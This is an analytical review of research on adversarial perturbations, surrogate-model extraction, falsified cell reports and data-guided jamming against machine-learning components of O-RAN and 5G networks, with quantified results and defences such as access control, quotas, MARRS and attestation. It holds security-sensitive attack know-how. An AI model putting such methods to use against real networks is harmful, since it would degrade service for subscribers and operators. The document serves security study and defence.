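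Gajjar and colleagues trained and attacked an rApp using real measurements from a city's mobile network, taken every 15 minutes for 40 days. That gives only 3,840 readings per cell, but an rApp makes decisions for many sectors at once. At one decision per sector every 15 minutes, an attacker who could observe 100 sectors would collect 9,600 decisions a day.

With six possible actions, a random error may do little harm, so the researchers computed targeted universal perturbations, which push every input towards one chosen action. Shutting down both capacity cells at a busy hour would do the most damage.

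| Surrogate | Fidelity | Chosen action, ε = 0.3 | Chosen action, ε = 0.5 | Any wrong action, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own design | 99.8% | 52.4% | 78.6% | 95.3% |
| ResNet | 99.8% | 30.2% | 59.1% | 89.6% |
| MobileNet | 99.6% | 20.9% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet | 99.4% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 63.8% |
| Single layer | 84.5% | 20.0% | 32.7% | 68.5% |

Fidelity again predicted attack success poorly. DenseNet agreed with the target on 99.4% of records but did no better here than the single layer, although it had been the best standard design against the jamming detector at ε = 0.5. The copying procedure requires the attacker to choose the standard design with the highest fidelity. That was ResNet, which would have succeeded 59.1% of the time instead of 68.8%.

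Larger perturbations did not always work better. DenseNet's success rate fell from 44.6% to 32.4% as the perturbation size, ε, rose from 0.3 to 0.5. Gajjar and colleagues attribute a similar dip at a smaller ε to clipping, which limits altered values to the permitted range. An attacker who cannot query the target would have trouble finding the best ε without trying several on the live network.

The success rates at ε = 0.5 are high partly because the changes are so large. If the researchers scaled utilisation from 0 to 1, a change of that size can make a cell that is 80% full look 30% full, and even a sensible power-saving program might then shut it down. At ε = 0.1, attacks using a surrogate with a different design from the target's produced the attacker's chosen action no more than 15% of the time.

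An attacker has much more time than when attacking an xApp. Tailoring perturbations to 500 inputs with DenseNet and a many-step method took just under 30 minutes, or 3.6 seconds per input. At that rate, an attacker could handle about 250 sectors between two readings. Gajjar and colleagues reasonably conclude that a universal perturbation is better suited to attacking thousands of cells, although an attacker could also spread the work over several machines.

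To measure the effect on users, the researchers used Keysight's RICtest, which emulates base stations and phones. It simulated one base station with three coverage cells, each overlapping two capacity cells. Each coverage cell had ten users, while the number in the capacity cells varied between 0 and 55. At a busy time, the attack made the rApp shut down two of the six capacity cells. Their users moved to the overlapping coverage cell, which could not serve everyone well, and downlink throughput dropped abruptly. The researchers plot the drop but give no percentage.

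This is good evidence that a wrong decision by the rApp would, unsurprisingly, hurt users, but weaker evidence of how often an attacker could cause one. The success rates come from recorded city data, where the rApp's decisions don't affect the loads, and the drop in throughput comes from a scripted emulation of one site. In a real network, the coverage cell's load would jump after the shutdown, and the attacker would have to keep hiding it to stop the rApp from switching the capacity cells back on. The operator's other safeguards might also intervene. A rule that keeps some headroom in the coverage cell would help only if it used measurements that the attacker couldn't alter.

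The rApp's use of past data creates another difficulty for the attacker, which Gajjar and colleagues do not discuss. In the emulator, the rApp reads the last 12 measurements of each cell. A universal perturbation assigns a separate change to each position in that history, so a measurement needs a different change each time it moves back one place. The attacker would have to rewrite the stored history before every decision. If the rApp kept its own record of earlier measurements, the attacker could alter only the newest one.

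### Earlier attacks with full knowledge of the model

Two earlier studies used white-box access to attack interference classifiers. In the first, *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) gave a hostile xApp complete knowledge of a classifier that distinguished clean signals from two kinds of interference. On synthetic data, tailored perturbations of size 0.04 reduced the classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to zero. They only simulated the effect on the network, and they used an ordinary web server in place of the RIC's shared database.

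Chiejina and colleagues moved the attack to an over-the-air testbed and targeted both versions of the jamming detector. Perturbations of size 0.1 reduced the spectrogram version's accuracy from 98% to zero and the measurement version's from 97.9% to 3.7%. They suggest that spectrograms are easier to attack because they contain many more values to change.

At that size, the attacks built on surrogate models were much weaker. With the best surrogate whose design differed from the target's, Gajjar and colleagues' spectrogram detector was still 70.7% accurate against tailored perturbations and 96.3% accurate against a universal one. In a direct comparison, they report that their surrogate-based attack needed an ε only 0.09 larger than the white-box attack did, and they call the two comparable.

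Their other results suggest that this depends heavily on the kind of perturbation. Interpolating between the sizes they tested gives the size needed to reduce the detector's accuracy to 50%:

| Perturbation | Surrogate with the target's design | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored | About 0.06 | About 0.26 |
| Universal | About 0.38 | About 0.43 |

Tailored perturbations were far less efficient when the attacker didn't know the target model's design, which fits Mamede and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer better between models that share a design. Knowing the design made little difference to universal perturbations, which had to be large either way.

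Chiejina and colleagues note that a person could see a perturbation of only 0.03 in a spectrogram. In a closed loop, no one inspects the spectrograms, so an attack with visible changes may still succeed. But a perturbation of 0.5 is more than ten times as large, and even a crude automatic check might catch it.

### Adversarial training and distillation

Gajjar and colleagues tested two defences that do not slow the xApp down. For adversarial training, they made seven altered versions of each of 1,500 spectrograms, with alterations ranging in size from 0.02 to 0.5, and trained the detector on all 12,000 images, including the originals.

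Defensive distillation uses the teacher and student method described earlier, but with a student of the same size as the teacher. The developer first softens the teacher's probabilities with a "temperature" T. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for class i, the softened probability is

Pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

With raw scores of 4 and 0, for example, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 98% and 2%, while a temperature of 10 gives 60% and 40%. The student trains on the more even probabilities from the higher temperature, which should make its output change more gradually and give an attacker weaker gradients.

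Both defences made the attack harder, but neither stopped it. To succeed against the distilled detector, the attacker had to increase the average change by only 0.05. With adversarial training, the attacker had to increase it by 0.16, to 0.35. That is about twice the average change of the largest universal perturbation in the main test, so the attack had to be considerably cruder. Gajjar and colleagues describe the protection as partial in their slides.

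The results for the rApp were similar, although distillation did better than adversarial training against small perturbations. The researchers had also helped adversarial training by using the attacker's own surrogate, DenseNet121, to create the training examples, whereas an operator would have to guess which surrogate an attacker might use.

Chiejina and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their tests, distillation restored the spectrogram detector's accuracy to 96% and the measurement version's to 98.3%, while adversarial training barely helped the spectrogram detector. The perturbation sizes used in training and testing probably explain most of the disagreement. Chiejina and colleagues trained only on perturbations of size 0.02 and tested sizes up to 0.1, while Gajjar and colleagues trained on and tested much larger ones. A distilled model may well resist small perturbations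 but fail against large ones.

The attacker's use of a surrogate may also matter. Distillation weakens the gradients of the operator's deployed model, but an attacker with a surrogate follows the surrogate's gradients instead. Gajjar and colleagues give this explanation, which fits Papernot and colleagues' results on hardened digit classifiers.

### How much of the harm comes from write access

An attacker who can overwrite the target's inputs may not need a surrogate. The hostile xApp could hide a jammer by saving a clean spectrogram and writing it over each jammed one. The detector classifies clean spectrograms correctly about 98% of the time, so this would work far more reliably than any of the universal perturbations. A hostile rApp could shut down a busy cell by reporting that it is nearly empty. Gajjar and colleagues did not compare their attack with these simple forgeries.

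Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, show that an attacker with write access can disrupt anomaly detection with little skill. They crashed all ten of the detectors they tested by replacing a few letters in stored messages with lookalikes from other alphabets.

A surrogate becomes useful to an attacker when the operator would catch forged inputs. The operator might reject exact repeats of old spectrograms, or compare a cell's reported load with the number of phones connected to it. The attacker then needs the smallest change that still produces the wrong decision, and a surrogate can help find it. But the universal perturbations had little effect at the sizes such checks might let through. At ε = 0.1, the jamming detector was still 90.2% accurate, even when the perturbation was computed on a surrogate with the same design as the detector.

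Averaging can also expose universal perturbations, a weakness that tailored ones avoid. Because the attacker adds the same pattern to every spectrogram, the average of many altered spectrograms shifts by almost exactly that pattern. An operator with a trustworthy set of older spectrograms could reveal the pattern by subtracting their average from the average of current ones.

Without write access, the hostile application could still copy the target, but it would need another way to change the target's input, such as shaping the radio signals themselves. The perturbation would then mix with the phone's signal, the jammer's signal and background noise before the base station recorded it, so the attacker could no longer set each pixel of the spectrogram separately.

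## How altered inputs reach the network, and whether a copy is needed

To do harm with a surrogate, an attacker must get altered inputs to the target model, and the network must act on the model's output. A hostile application that can rewrite the telemetry on a RIC, as in Gajjar and colleagues' experiments, sets the inputs directly. Most other attackers control much less, perhaps one cell or a few phones.

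| What the attacker controls | What they can change | Whether the result is a possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Stored telemetry | Any value they have permission to write | Only if they keep related values consistent |
| A cell's own reports | That cell's load, throughput and signal figures | Each value can be plausible, but may contradict reports from phones and other cells |
| Radio signals | The signal strength and quality that nearby equipment measures | Yes, but the attacker cannot set each value separately |
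| Ordinary traffic | The number, size, timing and contents of packets | Yes, if the packets are valid |
| Subscriber devices | Reported position and signal quality, and the cell a device connects to | Often, though some false movements are impossible |

Many published experiments avoid the problem of delivery by altering features in a dataset. If φ is the calculation that turns traffic x into features, they test

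f(φ(x) + η)

where the attacker adds η straight to the features. Someone outside the network can only change the traffic itself, by some δ, which gives

f(φ(x + δ))

Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Networks*, set three conditions for simulating the second case with recorded data. The attacker must be able to control the values being changed, any values that depend on those must change too, and the result must obey the protocol's rules, such as the maximum packet size. For example, when the researchers padded a flow's packets to raise its byte count, the flow's recorded duration changed as well.

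### A dishonest cell

Operators often share radio networks, so when a RIC decides which cell serves each phone, a function called traffic steering, it may be choosing between cells that belong to different companies. A company paid for each user it serves has a reason to make its cells look better than they are. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) presents APATE, an attack that deceives traffic steering in this way.

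On their testbed, traffic steering used four xApps:

1. The first stored the measurements that cells and phones reported.
2. The second picked out phones with poor service.
3. The third forecast the quality that each of these phones would get from each neighbouring cell.
4. The fourth used the forecasts and the operator's policy to decide which phones to move.

The dishonest cell altered its own reports to raise its forecasts. The cell's owner trained a surrogate of the forecasting model and sorted the surrogate's output into four levels, from poor to excellent. The owner then used a standard label-only attack to find small changes to the reports that would raise the level.

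The testbed connected an open-source RIC to a simulated network of six cells and 50 moving users. The attacker's cell served 4.27 users on average when it sent true reports and 10.61 when it sent false ones. Aizikovich and colleagues call this "248.5% greater", but 10.61 is 248.5% of 4.27, so the increase was about 148%. The average for one neighbouring cell that sent true reports fell from 14.34 users to 8.21. When two cells sent false reports at once, that neighbour served half its usual number of users.

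Aizikovich and colleagues did not test simpler false reports, such as always claiming excellent service, so it is unclear how much the surrogate helped. They also assumed that the attacker knew which forecasting method the network used. That method comes from an open-source project, so an attacker might be able to rebuild the model without extracting it.

A cell's false reports may look normal on their own but not fit the rest of the network's reports. Aizikovich and colleagues' detector, MARRS, detects this mismatch using autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on honest reports reconstructs those well and unusual ones badly. MARRS has two autoencoders for each cell. The first compresses recent reports from the cell and its users. The second reconstructs them from that compressed version and an average of the other cells'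 compressed versions. If the reconstruction is too far from the original, MARRS labels the reports untrusted.

MARRS was 99.2% accurate. It caught every altered report but also flagged about 1% of honest ones, so a network of 1,000 honest cells would get around ten false alarms in each reporting period. Judging several periods together removed the false alarms but missed some attacks. A version that used only the cell's own reports was 91.7% accurate. Aizikovich and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about MARRS and shaped the reports to get past it. Such an attacker would have a much stronger reason to build surrogates of both the forecasting model and MARRS.

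### Interference with radio measurements

Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing O-RAN Security*, attacked an xApp that decides which cell should serve phones near the edge of a cell's coverage. Phones measure the strength of the reference signals that nearby cells transmit, and the xApp uses these readings to score possible connections. A jammer that transmits over the reference signals can distort the readings without access to the network. The readings are real measurements of the distorted signals, so a check for impossible values might not catch the attack.

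A jammer would have difficulty altering the readings precisely. The simulated network had six cells and 50 phones, which makes 300 possible readings, and the attack chose a separate change for each. A real jammer's signal reaches every phone nearby, and its strength at each one depends on distance and obstacles. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that an attacker would struggle to reach every phone, and they also tested attacks on only some of them. They measured coverage as the data rate that all but the worst-served 5% of users exceed. With changes of up to 20 decibels, altering ten phones' readings cut coverage by 15%, and altering 20 phones' readings cut it by 22%.

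With all 50 phones affected and a limit of 9 decibels, an attacker with white-box access cut coverage by about 13%, and one with a surrogate cut it by about 10%. The surrogate had the same design as the xApp but random weights, and was never trained on the xApp's decisions, so it was not an extracted copy. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test random noise on the xApp, so the surrogate may have contributed little to the 10% cut.

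The researchers also tested random noise on a simple rule that connects each phone to the cell with the strongest signal. As the noise increased, the rule's coverage rose, because more random connections spread users more evenly, but the network's total capacity fell. This does not show that the rule is safer than the xApp, because only the xApp faced interference designed to mislead it. A jammer that knew the rule could try to make one cell look strongest to as many phones as possible. The attack on the xApp, by contrast, left total capacity unchanged, so an operator who monitored only capacity would have missed it.

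A jammer can also use a surrogate to choose when to transmit. *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks* (Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi, 2018) simulates a transmitter that uses a classifier to predict whether a shared channel is free, and sends a packet if it is. The jammer cannot query the classifier, so it listens for the acknowledgement that follows each successful packet and trains a neural network to predict the next acknowledgement. This surrogate imitates the transmitter only loosely, because the jammer measures signals at a different place and predicts successful packets rather than a free channel.

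| Jammer | Packets delivered per time slot |
|---|---|
| None | 0.766 |
| Random | 0.383 |
| Reacts to current signal strength, with the best threshold | 0.140 |
| Uses the surrogate | 0.050 |
| Uses the surrogate, but the transmitter defends itself | 0.216 |

The best simple jammer removed 82% of throughput without a surrogate. A jammer that used the surrogate left almost two-thirds less throughput than the simple jammer did. Jamming every slot would do the most damage, but it uses more power and is easy to detect, so the surrogate mainly helps a jammer that has to save energy or stay hidden.

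As a defence, the transmitter deliberately made a few wrong decisions when its classifier was most confident. These spoiled the jammer's training data and raised throughput to 0.216. Erpek and colleagues note that the defence does not work against the two simpler jammers. An attacker who noticed the defence could therefore do more damage by going back to reacting to signal strength than by using the spoiled surrogate.

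### Subscribers' own devices

The attacker in *Wild Networks* is an ordinary subscriber who knows roughly which measurements a model uses but can't see its output. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that this is the realistic case because the network combines a model's output with other information before acting, and an outsider sees only the combined effect on a busy network. Without the model's outputs to learn from, the attacker has to guess which input changes will make it perform worse. The researchers tried such guesses on six models they built from public datasets, and the changes made five of them perform worse.

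One of the five models divides transmission power among 20 phones in four cells according to the positions the phones report. When a single phone reported a position farther from its base station than its real one, its own spectral efficiency (the data rate it gets from a given amount of radio spectrum) rose by about 3%, while the other phones in its cell lost between 3% and 20%. The model's answer was correct for the position it received. An earlier black-box attack on the same model cut efficiency by up to 20%, but the attacker controlled all 20 phones.

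Another model predicts a phone's channel quality from its last 30 reports and keeps retraining on new ones. The attacker's phone reported a quality of zero once a minute, or in about 1% of its reports. The model's errors grew steadily, because every false value affected many later predictions as well as the retraining.

Guesses often failed, though, and Apruzzese and colleagues found them less effective overall than white-box and black-box attacks. When they padded the traffic of six devices to mislead a classifier that helps allocate network resources, the results changed a lot for three devices and only slightly for the other three. Changing only the packet count or only the byte count had no effect on a second model of channel quality.

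Every attempt against the sixth model failed because a subscriber can influence only two of its inputs, the hour and the day. The rest, such as the permitted packet delay, come from the network. An operator can get similar protection by removing features that outsiders control. Removing them stopped every attack on the second model of channel quality and reduced its accuracy by about 1% at most.

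In *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (2024), Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues attacked the kind of model an NWDAF might use to predict where phones will move, so that the network can prepare resources there. They simulated 10,000 commuters on an Indian operator's network layout. The model predicted which base station each phone would use and for how long, and was right 75% of the time.

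The researchers then added 100 hostile devices in pairs, each pair sharing one subscriber identity. The two devices stayed in different places and took turns connecting, so the network recorded one phone jumping back and forth. Average accuracy fell to 40%, and the attack used no surrogate model.

That figure makes the attack look more harmful than it was, because the model's accuracy for genuine subscribers did not change. The average fell because it now included the hostile devices' movements, which the model predicted badly. To lower the average that much, those devices, about 1% of the total, must have produced at least 47% of the recorded events. The danger is that an operator might mistake the drop for a change in people's habits and retrain the model on the false movements. Al Atiiq and colleagues did not test what retraining would do.

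Some of the jumps were also too fast for any real phone, so a simple speed check would catch them. A basic clustering method separated the hostile devices from the genuine ones, partly because the hostile devices switched at regular intervals, which an attacker could vary. The researchers also simulated a physically possible movement, in which one person carries a collection of phones along a route, but this had little effect on accuracy.

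### Traffic inside the core

An attacker who has reached the core network can send control messages from there, but may have to get them past an anomaly detector. *SAGE-5GC* (Manca, Scano and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 such detectors on malicious messages between the functions that manage data sessions and those that forward users' traffic. The attacker in these tests could query the detector directly and see its scores, and used no surrogate.

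They required each alteration to be feasible, meaning that some real message would produce the altered features, and compliant, meaning that the message would still follow the protocol and do its harm. They changed only the fields they judged to meet both conditions. They did not turn the altered records back into messages and send them, so they could not confirm that the attacks still worked.

A single random change never got past 14 of the 16 detectors. The researchers then used genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and vary the most successful changes, with up to 100 queries for each message. The resulting messages evaded 11 detectors at least 98% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the random method had only one attempt per message, but it suggests that an attacker needs some guidance.

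The detectors that performed best in ordinary tests were not the hardest to evade. Four combined detectors caught almost every unaltered attack, but the search evaded each of them at least 98% of the time. Four others resisted every attempt but had caught only 51% to 78% of the unaltered attacks. One detector, which scores each feature by how unusual its value is, caught 95% of unaltered attacks and was never evaded after Manca and colleagues rescaled its inputs to reduce the effect of extreme values. Without rescaling, the search had evaded it 98% of the time. About 95% of the malicious test messages came from one kind of flooding attack, so these results provide little evidence about the other four kinds.

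### Whether extraction is the main danger

In Benzaïd and Taleb's scenario, the attack relies on a surrogate, but simpler manipulation is often enough when the attacker controls the measurements. Falsifying a phone's position required no copy of the power-allocation model, and falsifying a cell's reports may not require one either. As with forged telemetry on a RIC, the changes need to be subtle only if somebody checks the reports.

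Extraction is more worrying where crude changes fail, as they did against Manca and colleagues' detectors. The attacker in that study was guided by the detector's scores. A surrogate could provide the same guidance without the operator seeing it, and could reduce the number of queries needed when there are many messages to disguise, as in a flood. But nobody has tested whether attacks built on copies of these detectors would work against the originals.

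Apruzzese and colleagues' objection about hidden outputs also applies to extraction. A subscriber must see a model's outputs either to find misleading inputs by querying it or to train a copy of it. Since a subscriber who sees the outputs can already search for misleading inputs without a copy, having one mainly makes the attack harder to detect and easier to repeat.

Extraction therefore looks like the lesser danger where a network accepts reports without checking them. As operators add checks such as MARRS, crudely falsified reports will work less often and surrogate models will become more useful to attackers.

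### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

The harm also depends on what the network does with the model's output. A threat analysis by the European standards body ETSI (2025), technical report TR 104 051, identifies the network functions at risk and describes how attackers might exploit them. It includes no experiments of its own.

| Function | Possible result of an attack |
|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Malicious activity passes as normal |
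| Root cause identification | The operator responds to the wrong fault |
| Predictive maintenance | False warnings distract staff, or equipment fails without warning |
| Self-healing | A repair leaves a weakness in place or adds a new one |
| Mobility optimisation | Phones move to worse cells |
| Load balancing | Particular cells become overloaded |

Fixed limits on what the control program may do can reduce the damage, whatever the model's answer. If a rule had stopped any cell from serving more than 20% above its usual number of users, the dishonest cell in the APATE experiment would have averaged at most about five users instead of more than ten. The same rule would cause trouble when a crowd left a stadium, so an operator has to trade protection against flexibility. The rule also needs a count of users that the cell can't falsify. Such limits don't help against an attacker who wants the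 network to ignore a real attack.

An operator that stops trusting the model can switch to a fallback rule, but the switch can do more harm than the attack. Without interference, Balakrishnan and colleagues' xApp gave 54% better coverage than the strongest-signal rule, so switching to that rule would lose about 35% of the xApp's coverage. The jamming attack reduced coverage by 13% at 9 decibels and by about 25% at most. An attacker could also trigger the fallback on purpose. Training the xApp to withstand interference was a better response in this case, as it raised coverage under attack by about 15%.

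Retraining can make an attacker's surrogate out of date, but it can also let false data into the model. Apruzzese and colleagues tested this with the traffic classifier and the six devices that padded their packets. Once at least half of these devices' training flows were altered, the classifier got worse for the whole network, although the six devices supplied at most 5% of the data. ETSI suggests that operators may need a separate test bed for training and evaluating new models. An operator could use one to compare each retrained model with the old one on trusted data, and reject the new model if it does worse. This is harder with a model that retrains continuously, such as the one that predicted channel quality from recent reports.

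Damage spreads further when one model controls many cells. Aizikovich and colleagues point out that a single near-real-time RIC can affect the service of thousands of phones. If all its cells use the same model, an attacker needs only one surrogate, and a universal perturbation computed on it may work in most of those cells. Giving each cell its own model would make the attack more work, but would leave each model with less training data. Separate models would not contain the damage, because neighbouring cells compete for the same users. The forecasting xApp in the APATE experiment fitted a separate model for each neighbouring cell, and the honest neighbour still lost almost half its users.

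## Access controls on network and edge interfaces

To copy a model, an attacker has to reach an interface, see the model's answers alongside the inputs that produced them, and collect enough of these pairs. To use the copy in an attack, the attacker must also get altered inputs to the original model. Operators control these steps separately, and an operator that strictly limits who can reach the interface may be lax about the other steps.

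Authentication verifies the caller's identity. It blocks outsiders who have no valid account, but it does not stop a supplier or partner who has one.

Authorisation determines what a known caller may read and write. It is probably the most useful control against a hostile application on a RIC. An application that can read telemetry but not another application's decisions lacks the outputs it needs to train a surrogate. Without write access, it also can't alter the target's stored inputs. Hiding decisions works less well when telemetry reveals them. If a power-saving rApp shuts down a cell, that cell's load drops to zero, and any application that reads load figures can infer the decision.

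Quotas limit how many answers a caller can collect. Suppose an operator allows one query a minute. At the average query counts that Tramèr and colleagues reported, the attacks would take this long:

| Target | Output | Queries | Time at one query a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | Scores | 41 | 41 minutes |
| Logistic regression, two classes | Labels | 827 | 14 hours |
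| Neural network, 20 hidden neurons | Scores | 5,410 | Nearly 4 days |
| Neural network, 20 hidden neurons | Labels | 108,200 | 75 days |

At that rate, nightly retraining would disrupt the attacks on the neural network but not those on logistic regression. The operator would have to limit reads from the shared database as well as calls.

Logging lets the operator find out afterwards who collected what, close the account and enforce a contract, but it does not block any of the steps. *Managing O-RAN Networks* (2024), a tutorial on building xApps, describes an urgent need to verify xApps' identities, control their access to shared resources and trace their activities. Aizikovich and colleagues mention inadequate logging among the risks that earlier work identified in O-RAN.

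### Where a model's answers are visible

| Interface | Who reads from it | What a reader can see |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data layer, the common database of the near-real-time RIC | xApps | Telemetry, and other xApps' decisions if they store them there |
| R1, between rApps and the non-real-time RIC | rApps | Data and services from the RIC and from other rApps |
| A1, between the two RICs | The near-real-time RIC | Policies that rApps have derived from their models' outputs |
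| Y1, from the near-real-time RIC to consumers of its analytics | The operator's own applications and outside companies | Recent performance figures for the radio network |
| NWDAF services | Core functions, other operators, partners | Statistics and predictions |
| Developer APIs | App developers | Mostly facts about one device, plus a few forecasts |

Gajjar and colleagues summarise the O-RAN Alliance's rules for applications. The RIC platform checks an xApp package's signature before installing it. The operator signs a certificate for each xApp, and the xApp and the platform use certificates to authenticate each other whenever they connect (mutual TLS). The RIC must authenticate an xApp before giving it access to the shared data layer. Role-based permissions then determine which data the xApp may use, and the operator can refine these permissions using attributes such as the xApp's function.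 Much the same rules apply to rApps on R1.

These rules leave the operator to decide what each role permits. Only the operator can judge whether one company's traffic-steering application needs to read the decisions of another company's anomaly detector. Sowjanya, Saini and colleagues note that current implementations of A1 and R1 rely mainly on TLS for security. TLS protects messages in transit but does not restrict a role that grants too much access.

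Rules for sharing data outside the network came later than rules for applications. In an undated statement, the O-RAN Alliance called the management layer that contains the non-real-time RIC a high-risk target and said it planned in 2024 to specify controls for exposing that layer's data to external systems.

For the core network, 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023) examined how one operator's NWDAF should share analytics with another's when a subscriber is roaming. It recommends access tokens that can specify which type of analytics a caller may receive, so a caller allowed to read load forecasts need not also receive reports on abnormal devices. The operator that supplies the analytics is responsible for limiting how much it reveals, and the study leaves the method to each implementation. The study is not a binding specification, so later 3GPP standards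 may differ.

The study also recommends encrypting stored trained models unless the model's producer and the storage platform belong to the same system, vendor and security domain. Encryption protects the stored weights from theft but does not prevent extraction through API queries.

Developers can obtain other network data through standard APIs, many of them from CAMARA, an open-source project under the Linux Foundation. A bank might use one to check whether a customer's phone number has recently moved to a new SIM card. Such answers come from the operator's records, so there is no model to copy. A few APIs involve forecasts, such as Connectivity Insights, which lets a developer ask whether the network is likely to meet an application's needs on a particular device. Where an API requires the subscriber's consent, a developer would struggle to collect answers about many strangers' phones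 but could still ask about its own phones.

3GPP's common API framework, CAPIF, gives operators a shared way to register outside callers, issue them tokens and log their calls. It also has optional caps on each caller's total calls and calls per second. An operator could therefore use standard tools to slow extraction, but it would have to choose the caps itself, and a cap high enough for a busy customer may still let an attacker extract the model.

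### Audits of open-source controllers

Published audits of open-source RICs have found basic controls missing. In a student research project, Wittemeier (2024) examined the code of the O-RAN Software Community and found neither encryption nor authentication on the A1 and E2 interfaces. The developers had also used outdated software and written credentials and certificates into the code, where anyone could read them.

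*A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) cites a tool for testing the servers that receive A1 policies. The servers from the Software Community and from µONOS, another open-source RIC, often did not support TLS or OAuth, the standard behind most access tokens. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) describes a penetration test of µONOS that found authentication flaws, insecure APIs and weak access control. In *Open RAN*, Salim and Lin attribute one of two vulnerabilities in the Software Community's code to insufficient access control.

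The remedies are routine. An operator can refuse unencrypted connections, require a token for every request, give each installation its own credentials and keep the software up to date.

Balint, Thimmaraju and Schmid, in *Covert Communication Channels in the O-RAN SC Near-Real Time RIC*, found two flaws in the component that manages telemetry subscriptions. The flaws let xApps communicate even when the network settings isolate them from each other. An attacker could use such a channel to combine permissions that look harmless on their own. One xApp might read a detector's inputs and another its decisions, and together they would have the pairs needed to train a surrogate. Besides fixing the flaws, an operator could grant permissions as if all applications from one supplier were a single application.

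The audits cover reference software, which anyone can install without the protections a commercial operator would add. They are good evidence that a RIC can work without the security its specifications require, but weak evidence of how often commercial RICs run without it. The attack experiments have a similar limitation, since Gajjar and colleagues ran their hostile xApp on an open-source RIC, which may have been easier to attack than an operator's.

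### Excessive permissions and misconfiguration

Even a RIC with every required control can give an application too much access. The danger is greatest when an application that only needs to read telemetry can also write it. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a hostile xApp could copy a traffic-steering model through the shared data layer. The xApp could read the model's inputs and outputs, or it could change a user's stored measurements and observe how the model's output responds. The paper argues that both methods would work but does not test either.

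Write access to the databases would let an observer create inputs near the decision boundary instead of waiting for them to occur. According to Dayaratne and colleagues, the O-RAN Alliance's security group has noted that the databases lack authentication or authorisation.

One recommended control is least privilege, which means giving each application only the data and functions its task requires. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) describes a way to enforce it, in which an xApp must request access from a central server and receives a signed token that lists what it may do. A token can still allow too much if the policy behind it is too broad, so operators also need to review their policies regularly.

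Bad settings can arise without an attacker. Yungaicela-Naula, Sharma and Scott-Hayward (2024), in *Misconfiguration in O-RAN*, attribute most of them to human error and distinguish slips, mistakes from a lack of knowledge, and deliberate shortcuts under a heavy workload. An engineer takes such a shortcut by giving a new rApp access to the whole telemetry store to save the time of listing the fields it needs. Open RAN creates many opportunities for error because it combines equipment from several vendors, different software versions and sometimes several operators on the same infrastructure.

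Yungaicela-Naula and colleagues also cite a finding by the security company Positive Technologies that faulty configuration caused one in three successful attacks on 4G networks. Misconfiguration is therefore a plausible route into a newer network, but the figure covers all kinds of attacks and doesn't measure how often the settings around a model are wrong.

*Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) proposes measurements that would help operators catch such errors. One counts how often a system's settings depart from the agreed security profile. Another measures the share of required events and details that the logs contain. This would matter when investigating suspected copying, because a log that records an application's logins but not its database reads would not show what data the application had read.

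### Checks after installation

A valid signature shows that a package is the one its supplier signed, but not how the program will behave later. Gajjar and colleagues warn that hostile code can stay dormant until after installation, and that most RICs don't monitor the behavior of running applications.

*rApp/xApp Attestation* (Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight O-RAN security documents, most of them from 2026, and found none that required operators to check whether a running application is still in its approved state. One document mentions such a check as a possible requirement but raises doubts about whether it is feasible.

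Alimohammadi and colleagues built a prototype to address those doubts. The RIC sends an xApp a fresh value, and the xApp computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of that value combined with its own program code in memory. The RIC performs the same calculation on a trusted copy of the code and compares the two hashes. For an xApp of about 10 megabytes, the whole check took under 40 milliseconds with each of four hash functions. The researchers have not yet tested the prototype with many xApps at once or on a heavily loaded network.

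The check detected changes to existing code and the injection of new code, but missed changes elsewhere in memory. A model's weights may well be stored there, so an attacker could replace them unnoticed. More importantly for extraction, an application that was hostile from the start would pass, because it would match the copy that the operator approved. Attestation therefore helps against tampering with an honest supplier's software, but not against a dishonest supplier.

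To guard against a dishonest supplier, an operator has to check a third-party application more closely before installing it. *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for ORAN RIC Applications* (2026) considers what further evidence the operator should ask for before letting the application run.

### Partners with legitimate access

Some attackers don't need to defeat any access control. *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* (Ganiyu, Ron and colleagues, 2025) tests what a company could do with Y1 access that an operator has granted it. The company holds valid certificates, receives one cell's performance figures every second and secretly forwards them to a jammer near the cell.

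On an over-the-air testbed with one base station and one user device, the researchers sent data in bursts that filled about 75% of the session. One jammer used the Y1 figures to transmit only when the cell was carrying traffic.

| Jammer | Share of time transmitting | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 100% | 45.4% |
| Guided by Y1 figures | 73% | 40.5% |
| Random | 56% | 23.4% |

In a second test, the jammer could transmit for only 10% to 25% of the session, and the traffic switched between three speeds and silence. The jammer first sorted 227 earlier reports into groups with similar traffic, then attacked only when the newest report fell into the busiest group. When it could transmit for 25% of the session, it cut throughput by 18.1%, compared with 11.9% for a random jammer. At 10%, the cuts were 11.5% and 11.1%. The random jammer did less damage at 20% than at 10%, so chance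 probably had a large effect on these results.

The advantage would shrink in a busy cell. The test cell had a single user and was often silent, while a cell with dozens of active phones rarely is. Ganiyu and colleagues also did not compare their jammer with one that only listens for transmissions, like the one in Erpek and colleagues' simulation. Open-source RICs did not yet support Y1, so Ganiyu's team wrote its own version, which supplied some figures that the specification does not explicitly list.

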